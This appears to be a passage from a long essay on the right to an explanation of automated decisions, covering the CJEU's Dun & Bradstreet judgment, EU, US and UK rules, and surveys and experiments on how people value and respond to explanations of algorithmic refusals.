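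By then, the Austrian data protection authority had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind CK's score. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told CK. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court held that nobody could understand the score from that.

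The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling on the ground that CK had received enough. CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, and the expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
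- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the account. CK had good reason to check it, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had led to the refusal of a contract worth ten euros a month. The Vienna court pointed out that a right to information would be useless if companies could satisfy it with false information, and it referred the case to the CJEU.

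### What the Court required

The CJEU settled the scholars' dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The Court relied mainly on the argument about contesting decisions. The main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

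The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. It must therefore be faithful, although the Court did not use that term. An account that sounds right but describes some other calculation would break the law. The Court also held that a company does not meet its duty by merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, since neither is concise or easy to understand. This rules out the most faithful account available for many systems, such as a printout of a neural network's weights. The company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it.

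People must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court added that, for a credit assessment like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation of Wachter and colleagues. The lender with the simple rule could probably comply by writing that it used income, debt and missed payments, and that an income of 35 would have led to approval.

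Such a letter could leave a clerical error undetected, as Huang and Grote fear. The Court pointed to a separate part of Article 15 that lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and check it for errors. An applicant who used both rights would find the missed payment that had been recorded by mistake, but they would have to think of asking for the file.

The judgment also requires Dun & Bradstreet to give access to the credit profile it supplied to the operator and to explain why the result differed from the one it had reported to CK. National courts had sometimes asked for much less. Górski describes an Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling under which companies needed to disclose only the average weights of their factors over all cases. Income can carry half of the total weight on average, yet a particular person can still be refused mainly because of a poor credit history. Average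 weights alone now seem unlikely to count as an explanation of one person's result.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had excluded access, as a general rule, whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores would have. The person may receive less than the full information but should still receive some.

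CK may therefore never see the formula, but a judge who has it can compare it with the explanation CK received, perhaps with an expert's help. This partly answers the Vienna court's worry about false information, since people who receive an explanation can seldom tell whether it is faithful. The protection depends on someone bringing a case, however, and CK's took years.

American courts have been more willing to leave the formula secret. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a sentence for which the judge had consulted COMPAS, the proprietary score for predicting reoffending. According to Górski, the courts accepted that nobody could explain COMPAS because it was proprietary, as long as there was a separate rationale for the decision. Buijsman's proposal also takes the reasons for a decision from somewhere other than the opaque system. But Buijsman's insurance employees do not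 see the software's advice, whereas the sentencing judge had seen the score, and nobody can establish how much it influenced the sentence.

### Two newer European rights

The EU has since put a right to an explanation into two other laws. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers lending to consumers. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that organisations make with certain high-risk systems, including many of those used in recruitment and public services. The three rights differ mainly in how automated a decision must be for them to apply and in what the organisation must explain.

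| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similar effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
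| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation that used the system |
| What it must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
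| Related rights | Human intervention, expressing a view, contesting the decision (Article 22) | Human intervention, expressing a view, asking for a review | None in the article itself |

The directive is the most useful of the three for borrowers. If a bank employee looks at a score, reads the file and then refuses the loan, the GDPR right may not apply, because the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. The directive's right applies even then, as long as automated processing was involved. The directive also limits what may count as a reason. Article 18(3) requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and only as far as necessary and proportionate. A borrower who learns that a lender looked at his friends on social media can therefore object to the use of that information as well as to the result.

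Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive covers that. Since the CJEU's judgment, the GDPR also covers many decisions that no person took part in. Article 86 matters most when a person makes a decision with the help of an AI system, for instance when a recruiter reads a ranking of candidates and then chooses whom to interview. A rejected candidate could ask what part the ranking played and what else counted. Patients gain little from Article 86, because it refers to one list of high-risk systems, and medical software usually counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act. A patient whose doctor had consulted a system like Watson would normally have to rely on the doctor for reasons.

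The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for the listed high-risk systems to December 2027, which makes it unclear whether people can already use Article 86. The article is outside the chapter that contains those duties, which suggests that people can. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in that chapter. An organisation that received a request before December 2027 could argue that it did not yet have to answer, and only a court could settle the point.

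People may not get an explanation even when they have a legal right to one from the correct organisation. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty often lacks the technical evidence to reconstruct a decision. An employer that rents a ranking tool may know no more about it than the candidate does. The SCHUFA judgment reduces this problem for credit scores by placing the duty on the agency that calculates them, but Article 86 places it on the organisation that uses the system.

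### Rules in the United States and Britain

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has long had one for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that turns somebody down must give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, stated in circulars that using a complex model did not excuse a lender from this duty. The Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the duty in the Act remains, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

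An American notice to the refused applicant might list "missed payment" and "income" as reasons. It would not have to say that an income of 35 would have been enough, so it would be less useful for planning than the counterfactual the CJEU had in mind. But an applicant who had never missed a payment would find the notice more useful than the counterfactual, because they could see the error in the letter.

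Colorado has gone beyond credit. Its AI statute, re-enacted in May 2026 as SB 26-189, will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. New York City instead requires notice and bias audits for automated hiring tools. That policy fits Krishnan's view that statistics can reveal discrimination without explanations, but a candidate harmed by a single mistake would learn nothing about it from an audit.

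In Britain the debate is about whether to have a dedicated AI law at all. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the existing law as "patchy and confused" and called on 14 September for an AI bill and a new regulator. It criticised the opacity of AI systems and was also concerned that people often do not know a system has affected them. This weakens any right that depends on a request, because someone who believes a person read their application will not ask how a machine scored it. The committee also objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Its 20 recommendations include duties of due diligence for developers, as Rijo reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The recommendations do not bind the government, but it had two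 months to respond to them.

### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks European lawyers have been asking for the wrong kind of explanation. Developers created the methods for explaining opaque models so that they could find faults in their own systems, but consumers need knowledge they can act on. A bank that sends a rejected customer the output of such a method complies with the law on paper but leaves the customer no better informed, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

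Górski's remedy is to require justification as well as explanation, a distinction drawn from the philosophy of science. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the result, not a report of which neurons fired or how his mind wandered during the trial. A Polish court that relies on an expert witness must also give such an argument and cannot simply announce that the expert has decided. Górski wants banks to treat bought-in credit scores the same way, by giving customers an argument based on the facts of their case and the applicable legal and contractual terms.

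The paper's conclusion is less radical than its title. Górski would keep technical explanations and reads the right to an explanation as including both kinds of reason. This reading has some official support. Under European guidelines on automated decisions, organisations should say why they consider the categories of data they used pertinent, and Berlin's data protection authority has required a justification of automated decisions. Górski also relies on the Consumer Credit Directive, which mentions the "significance and effects" of automated processing as well as its logic. This wording is weaker support, because a bank can describe exactly how much a score affected its decision without saying whether the score deserved that weight.

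One of Górski's examples suggests that technical explanations are more useful than the paper allows. A customer learns that the bank would have approved the loan for someone aged 50 or younger. This doesn't help a 55-year-old who wants the loan next year, but as Górski acknowledges, it could be very helpful in a discrimination claim. A bank free to choose its own justification might never have mentioned age.

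The CJEU has already accepted part of Górski's complaint by ruling that a complex formula is not an explanation. CK can now demand to know how Dun & Bradstreet used the data and what would have changed the result, but the judgment does not require the company to show that its factors reliably predict whether somebody will pay ten euros a month.

Researchers have found it hard to match explanation methods to legal requirements. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived separate requirements for such methods from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and fiduciary duties (duties to act in another party's interest). In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars judged explanations from current methods, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The scholars' verdicts depended closely on whether an explanation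 would help people exercise their rights. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that the academic literature meant to connect explanation methods with the law mostly fails to do so.

Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. The risk is that a justification can be accurate without giving the real reason for the decision. Suppose the lender that refused the loan writes that it counted the missed payment heavily because 12 in 100 past borrowers with a missed payment defaulted, compared with 4 in 100 of the others. The applicant could dispute the payment, ask for the figures or argue that they do not support such a large penalty. But if the lender's model had refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, every figure in the letter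 could be correct and the applicant would still be contesting a reason the model had not used. Such a letter would not meet the Court's "actually applied" standard, so a justification can satisfy the GDPR only if it is also a faithful explanation.

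## What people say they want: surveys and citizens' juries

The arguments for a right to an explanation do not depend on how many people want one, but designers and regulators often also predict that users will refuse a system that cannot explain itself. An early source of this belief is a survey from Stanford, where a group had built MYCIN a few years earlier.

### What doctors asked for in 1980

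Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, collected questionnaires from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on computing in medicine, and the other 61 taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby in affiliation with it. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer adviser on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the results:

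| Requirement | Average rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 | 1 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 | 2 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 | 6 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | 13 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 14 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 15 |

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. The ratings do not support so strong a claim, because they compare explanation only with perfect accuracy. A doctor who thinks it unreasonable to demand that a machine never err may still care a great deal about how often it errs. No item on the list covered how accurate an adviser had to be, or how much accuracy a doctor would give up for an explanation. Teach and Shortliffe themselves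 advised designers that physicians would accept a system as good as a human expert if it could also explain itself.

The sample was also unusual. Most of the physicians had chosen to attend a course on medical computing, and of the 149 other doctors who received the questionnaire, only 41% returned it. Teach and Shortliffe warn in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to all American physicians, although they write in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. The course was taught by people who were developing such systems. It raised the average rating over all 15 requirements from 0.44 to 0.72 but left their order unchanged. Only half of the participants filled in the questionnaire a second time.

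### Ratings and a slider

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked members of the public how important explanations were and whether they would trade them for accuracy. They ran seven studies with 2,475 people in total.

Participants read short descriptions of AI applications and rated how important it was for each system to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Two samples matched the American and British populations in age, gender and race. Their average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68, above the midpoint of 3. High-stakes applications scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones, and applications that allocated something scarce scored almost 0.6 points higher than the rest. In a smaller study, the typical rating was 5 for a system that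 reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises photographs. Ratings did not clearly differ between systems that made the decision and those that only advised a person.

High stakes and scarcity usually occurred together in these applications, so Nussberger and colleagues also varied them separately. They described the same decision, such as who gets a vaccine, with high or low stakes and with plentiful or scarce supplies. Each factor independently raised the ratings, stakes by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49. The system's accuracy had much less effect. People still rated explanation as more than moderately important for a system that was right 90% of the time.

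Participants weighed accuracy against explanation on a slider, where 0 meant indifference and negative values meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people recruited online and −0.32 in a US-representative sample of 1,344. The preference for accuracy was stronger when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, although these differences were tiny in the larger study, where each person saw only one combination.

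So people cared most about explanations in the same situations where they were most willing to give them up. Both can be true because a rating measures how much someone wants one thing, while a trade-off measures how much they want it compared with another. Suppose higher stakes raise a person's concern for explanation from 2 to 4 and for accuracy from 3 to 6. The person now cares twice as much about explanation, but the gap in favor of accuracy has grown from 1 point to 2.

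The ends of the slider make the averages hard to interpret. One end stood for a "completely accurate" system that was "not at all explainable", and the other for a "completely explainable" system that was "not at all accurate". A system that is always wrong is useless, so some people may have moved away from that end just to get one that worked. It is also odd to treat the midpoint as indifference, because if it means being right half the time, the system does no better than chance on yes-or-no decisions. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

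The choice was so tilted towards accuracy that the preference for it was surprisingly modest. The spread of answers in the larger study implies that the average was less than a quarter of the way from the middle of the scale to the accurate end. People still seem to have valued explanation considerably, but researchers would have to offer them a choice between realistic systems to find out how much.

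### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019 two citizens' juries in England considered a more realistic choice. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question, discuss it and vote. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries together with a health research centre in Manchester. One jury sat in Manchester and the other in Coventry, each for five days. The organisers selected 18 members for each jury to resemble the English population. Both juries heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanation.

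The jurors then chose among three imaginary systems in four situations. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) gives their accuracy as 75%, 85% and 95%. The least accurate system did worse than a human expert but let people trace its reasoning from start to finish. The middle one matched an expert and could show which factors were important but not how they mattered. The most accurate one beat the experts and explained nothing. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the votes of the 36 jurors:

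| Decision | 75%, full explanation | 85%, partial explanation | 95%, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

High stakes alone cannot account for this pattern, because prosecution is also serious and most jurors there gave up accuracy for at least a partial explanation. Their reasons suggest that what a person could do with the explanation mattered more. Jurors thought a stroke patient needed fast treatment and would seldom ask how the doctors had reached the diagnosis. Of the kidney case, one group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use the reasons to improve the next application, and an offender could learn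 what to work on. Jurors also wanted explanations in these two cases so that people could challenge a decision or check it for bias. Without special knowledge of the subject, the jurors largely made the philosophers' arguments about contesting and planning.

The jurors also doubted that accuracy meant the same thing in every case. A scan either shows a stroke or does not, but they did not believe there was always one best person for a job. One juror thought accuracy was less important in the criminal case because the data were "so subjective anyway". Others favoured the opaque system because they thought it would remove the prejudices of individual police officers.

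According to the ICO, most jurors wanted AI systems to explain the kinds of decisions that people usually explain, and to give similar explanations. Only one juror wanted explanations in situations where a human decision-maker would not normally give any, and none thought that every AI decision needed an explanation.

The jurors may have judged the medical cases differently partly because of the witnesses they heard. Witnesses on those cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. On the other two cases, the jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The ICO also concedes that the design arguably overstated the accuracy of some systems and left out how they might fail in unfamiliar conditions. If Rudin is right that simple models often predict as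 well as complex ones, the jurors were choosing between accuracy and explanation when they could have had both.

The juries had only 36 members in total, and jurors who deliberate together influence one another. In the vote on job applicants, the Manchester jury split evenly, with six jurors for each system, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system. The small sample and the jurors' influence on one another hardly matter for the medical votes, because those were so lopsided.

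Doctors may see medical AI differently from the public. Van der Veer and colleagues cite Diprose and colleagues' survey of 170 physicians, in which 88% preferred explainable to unexplainable AI. Like the Stanford physicians, these doctors did not have to give up any accuracy for explanations. Unlike patients, they must also answer for the treatment, which gives them an added reason to want explanations.

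### The same choice in a few minutes

Hunsicker, König and Langer gave a similar choice to 468 people online, most of them British, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025). Each participant acted as someone choosing a system for one of four uses: assessing the risk of an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. The three systems had the same accuracy figures as those in the juries, and the more accurate systems were again less transparent.

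People again favoured accuracy more in medicine, where the odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high as in hiring or credit, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But the difference was much smaller than in the juries. In the researchers' statistical model, roughly 40% of participants chose the most accurate system for the medical task, compared with a little over a quarter for hiring. Across all four uses, the average choice was almost exactly the middle system. Together, context and two other factors the researchers varied explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices.

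The jurors may have been so much more united for several reasons. They had five days of evidence and discussion, whereas the online participants took about two minutes on average to choose. A slowly developing eye disease also leaves more time for questions than a stroke. And someone buying a system for a hospital may expect to justify its results to others, which a patient does not have to do. Hunsicker and colleagues tested part of this by telling some participants that they would have to justify their choice of system, but the effect depended on which inattentive participants they excluded, so they did not interpret it.

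Preferences also varied with personal attitudes. People inclined to trust automated systems tended to favour accuracy, and people who enjoy exploring technology tended to favour transparency. However, Hunsicker and colleagues measured these attitudes only after people had chosen a system, so the choice may have influenced their answers.

### The Danish experiment

A Danish study from 2021 reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about medicine. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 adults from a sample designed to represent the Danish population. Each person made 12 choices. In each, they saw three imaginary hospital systems that differed in six attributes, and picked the best one or none. From these choices the researchers estimated how much each attribute counted:

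| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well the system performs | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the diseases are | 1.5% |

The weights come from scores for the individual options, which can be added up to compare whole systems. A decision as explainable as a physician's adds 1.11 to a system's appeal, and one with no explanation subtracts 0.84. Performing significantly better than a physician adds 0.27, and performing equally well subtracts 0.32. With everything else the same, the average Dane in the study would have chosen a system that matches a physician in both explainability and performance, which scores 0.79, over an unexplained system that performs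 significantly better, which scores −0.57.

Performance carries so little weight partly because none of the imaginary systems did worse than a physician. An attribute's weight depends on how much the options differ on it. If a survey offered cars that all cost nearly the same, buyers would appear to care little about price. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have increased the weight of performance, but they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce such systems. They also described performance in words, so "significantly better" could mean either two or twenty more correct diagnoses per hundred.

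This partly explains why the Danes and the English jurors differed. The jurors' fully explained system was less accurate than a human expert, and people may insist on a doctor's level of accuracy before they consider anything else. But the jurors could also have chosen a system that matched the experts' accuracy and offered a partial explanation, and it received only seven of their 72 medical votes. Perhaps they thought a list of important factors was a poor substitute for what a doctor would say, or perhaps the figures 85% and 95% made the additional errors easier to imagine than the Danish wording did.

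Making a physician responsible for the decision had the largest weight, nearly as much as all the other attributes together, yet most surveys about explanation leave it out. People may want an explanation partly for the assurance that somebody they can question will answer for the result. The jurors touched on this too when they said that doctors should still give patients the news about a kidney and answer their questions, even if the matching system explained nothing.

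### When people can skip the explanation

All these participants were judging imaginary systems, so their answers cannot show whether an explanation would make them accept a real refusal. Testing that requires an experiment in which some people who are refused receive an explanation and others do not. The answers also cannot show whether people would look at an explanation if they had to ask or pay for it.

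Some people seem willing to pay for explanations. In the study *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants first received free financial advice and later said what they would pay for it. They offered more for advice that came with a short general explanation of the system, or with an account of its performance, than for advice with no explanation. However, an account of performance is evidence that the advice is good and doesn't explain why the system gave that particular advice.

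Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, observed what people did when explanations were optional. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They could see an AI system's prediction of who would repay, and many could also see an explanation of it. About 80% chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes the paper's December 2025 version.

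The gap was wider among participants who earned a bonus only if the borrower repaid than among those who received a fixed bonus. Those with a stake in repayment were more likely to seek the prediction and less likely to seek the explanation, by about ten percentage points when the experiment drew attention to fairness. They had a financial motive to avoid the explanations, because participants who learned that the system penalised borrowers for being female or not white more often overrode its profitable recommendation. The difference in avoidance faded when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details or presented the explanations as purely financial. Chan therefore interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance rather than a dislike of extra reading.

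According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, participants who could fine the loan officers fined those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had played a part 51% more.

Chan's experiment suggests that a lender cannot rely on its staff to uncover unfair decisions through optional explanations, at least when their pay depends on the outcome. It does not suggest that borrowers would turn explanations down, because a refused borrower, unlike a loan officer deciding about someone else, loses nothing by learning that the system discriminated. A right to an explanation that borrowers can use themselves therefore avoids the problem of relying on staff.

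People can also undervalue explanations without any such motive. In Chan's second experiment, participants assessed a loan that the system had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They stated what they would pay to learn whether this was the reason. Chan then told them, for free, that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if it showed that the gap was behind the label, participants would now know that the system had misjudged the borrower. Yet the average offer fell by 25.6%, and it rose only when Chan guided participants through the reasoning.

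People who are given an explanation may not read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would examine every explanation with equal care, but found that many did not read them in detail. Participants paid more attention when the system surprised them. If this is typical, people will check an explanation least carefully when the advice agrees with their first impression, even if both are wrong.

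People also don't necessarily prefer the explanation that tells them most about the system. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), 135 of 698 participants justified their preferences by whether an explanation mentioned factors they considered important or unnecessary. Some dismissed gender, age and marriage as irrelevant to the decision. If a lender's system did use gender, these people might prefer an explanation that left it out, but that explanation would be less faithful to the system and would hide a possible ground for a complaint.

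## Experiments on whether explanations make decisions more acceptable

Experiments on acceptance usually present participants with a refusal, which is nearly always hypothetical. Researchers choose at random who also gets an explanation, then compare how fair or trustworthy the groups find the decision, or how likely they are to appeal.

### Three refusals from German authorities

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed three official letters of refusal to 4,250 adults who resembled the German population in age, gender and education. In one case, an asylum seeker had asked to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lived. In another, a mother wanted a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance. In the third, a graduate in business psychology had applied for a master's degree in psychology.

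Half of the participants read letters signed by an official called Meyer. The other half read unsigned letters with a note that the authority had decided "completely automatically and without human involvement". Within each half, five groups of about 425 people got different reasons. The mother's letter always began by regretting that the authority could not offer her a place. It then continued in one of five ways:

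- **No reason.** The letter ended there.
- **Empty reference.** The allocation was "based on the applicable regulations for the allocation of places in daycare facilities".
- **Abstract rule.** The allocation was "based on the capacities of the selected daycare facilities", so that children would get care close to home and on the desired date.
- **Counterfactual.** After the same rule, the mother learned that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres "further away from your place of residence".
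- **Cause.** After the same rule, she learned that "there is currently no daycare place available" at the centres she had chosen.

Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, each from 1 to 7. These are the averages of the two ratings over all three cases:

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 |
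| Empty reference | 3.63 | 2.94 |
| Abstract rule | 3.60 | 3.13 |
| Counterfactual | 3.98 | 3.76 |
| Cause | 4.04 | 3.87 |

(In their appendix, Henning and Langenbach seem to have swapped the automated figures for counterfactual and cause. The table has them in the order that fits the rest of the results.)

Henning and Langenbach found that an empty reference raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by 0.30 points, an abstract rule by 0.48, a counterfactual by 1.10 and a cause by 1.22, after adjusting for the scenario and the participants' backgrounds. The letters giving a counterfactual or a cause also contained the rule, so applying the rule to the person's own case added another 0.6 or 0.7 points. The small overall difference between counterfactual and cause may be due to chance.

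Reasons about the individual case raised ratings of human decisions by 0.74 points for a counterfactual and 0.82 for a cause, less than they raised ratings of automated ones. They therefore narrowed the gap between human and automated decisions from at least 0.47 points with the other letters to about 0.2. An automated refusal with a cause scored higher than a human refusal with only a general reason. Henning and Langenbach point out that German administrative law allows authorities to leave out reasons in some cases because the decision is automated. On these results, leaving out reasons harms perceived fairness more when the decision is automated than when a human makes it.

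Still, no version of the automated letter reached 4, the midpoint of the scale. Ratings also varied far more between people than between letters. In each scenario, the reasons, the type of decision-maker and everything the researchers knew about the participants together explained only 7% to 12% of the variation in ratings.

### A rule that made a refusal look wrong

The averages hide some odd differences between the three cases. The asylum seeker's counterfactual was that the authority would have agreed if his wife or minor child had lived in Hamburg instead of his sister. He could not act on this, but it raised the ratings by 0.80 points, at least as much as the cause did (0.63). The mother could have acted on hers by applying to centres farther away, but it raised the ratings by 1.06 points, clearly less than the cause did (1.46). The English jurors had valued explanations that people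 could use to plan, but that kind of usefulness does not seem to account for these ratings. Perhaps participants took the advice to look farther away as blaming the mother for wanting a centre nearby.

In the university case, the abstract rule raised perceived fairness by only 0.17 points, while the empty reference raised it by 0.51. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the rule was too long. Another possible explanation is that the rule did not seem to justify the rejection. It set the admission limit at a final grade of 2.10, and participants already knew that the applicant had 1.90, which is better than the limit because lower grades are better in Germany. The applicant lacked enough credit in physiological and biological psychology, with 8 points instead of 10, but only the letters with a counterfactual or a cause mentioned this.

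A participant who compared the two grades had good reason to think the university had made a mistake, while the empty reference gave participants nothing to compare. If this is why the rule was rated so poorly, participants were using the explanation to question a decision that looked wrong, which is what advocates of explanations hope people will do. An authority that cared only about the ratings would conclude that it should not disclose the rule.

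### Losing a court case

Marius Claudy of University College Dublin and colleagues asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that the court had decided with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and some no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

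| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in it) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The rise of 1.4 points in cognitive trust is large, and a general account of the AI reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the particular recommendation. But participants who had received an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. The release doesn't name a journal. It also doesn't quote either explanation, so readers cannot judge how much information each contained. It mentions no group that received an explanation that contained no information, so some of the improvement may have come from getting any answer at all.

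### Respect or reassurance

Both experiments draw on research into procedural justice, which began long before courts or public offices used AI. Psychologists found that people judge an authority by how it reaches its decisions as well as by what it decides. Someone who loses after a fair procedure is more likely to accept the result and obey the law.

Claudy and colleagues think that an explanation makes a procedure feel fair mainly because it signals respect. When a court explains what happened, the loser feels that it took the case seriously. According to the release, respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Researchers usually calculate such a share in two steps. Suppose an explanation raises trust by 1.4 points in total and felt respect by 1.5 points, and each extra point of respect goes with 0.6 points more trust. Then respect accounts for 1.5 × 0.6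 = 0.9 points of the rise in trust, or 64%.

Only the first of these numbers comes from a randomised comparison. The experiment did not randomise how respected people felt, so the 0.6 is a correlation between two answers from the same person. A participant who already thinks well of courts will probably report more respect and trust, and someone who finds the explanation convincing may rate everything highly. The share could therefore be much smaller than 61%.

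Another possibility is that an explanation reassures people about the quality of the decision. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. Giving the parties a hearing reduced the gap, and so did making the AI's rulings easier to interpret. People seemed to favor human judges more because they believed a human would be accurate and thorough than because they had doubts about how the parties felt.

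In Henning and Langenbach's data, giving a cause raised ratings of the applicant's treatment by 1.09 points and ratings of the decision itself by 0.94. This fits the idea that explanations work mainly by improving how people see the procedure, but it does not settle it, because participants barely distinguished between the two questions and their answers had a correlation of 0.88. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) measure the narrower concept of informational fairness, which is whether people think they have received adequate information about a process and its outcomes. A person can feel well informed without feeling respected, so an experiment that varied a letter's courtesy separately from its content could separate the two effects.

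What an explanation must contain depends on why people want one. Reassuring them that a decision was correct requires information that bears on its correctness, but if they mainly want respect, a court could provide that with a courteous letter that contains no information about the decision.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers call an explanation without content placebic, after the sugar pill. The idea comes from an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978. A researcher asked people at a library copier to let them go first with five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the reason was "I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. When it was "I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copier, 93% agreed.

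Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as a request for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The last ten learned that the app used these details to calculate her calorie needs and body mass index, and saw how certain the app was of each recommendation.

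Four people chose the salad in both the group with empty explanations and the group with real ones, while nobody did in the group without explanations. Trust ratings were also similar for empty and real explanations, and mostly higher than with none. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those with real explanations and two of those with none.

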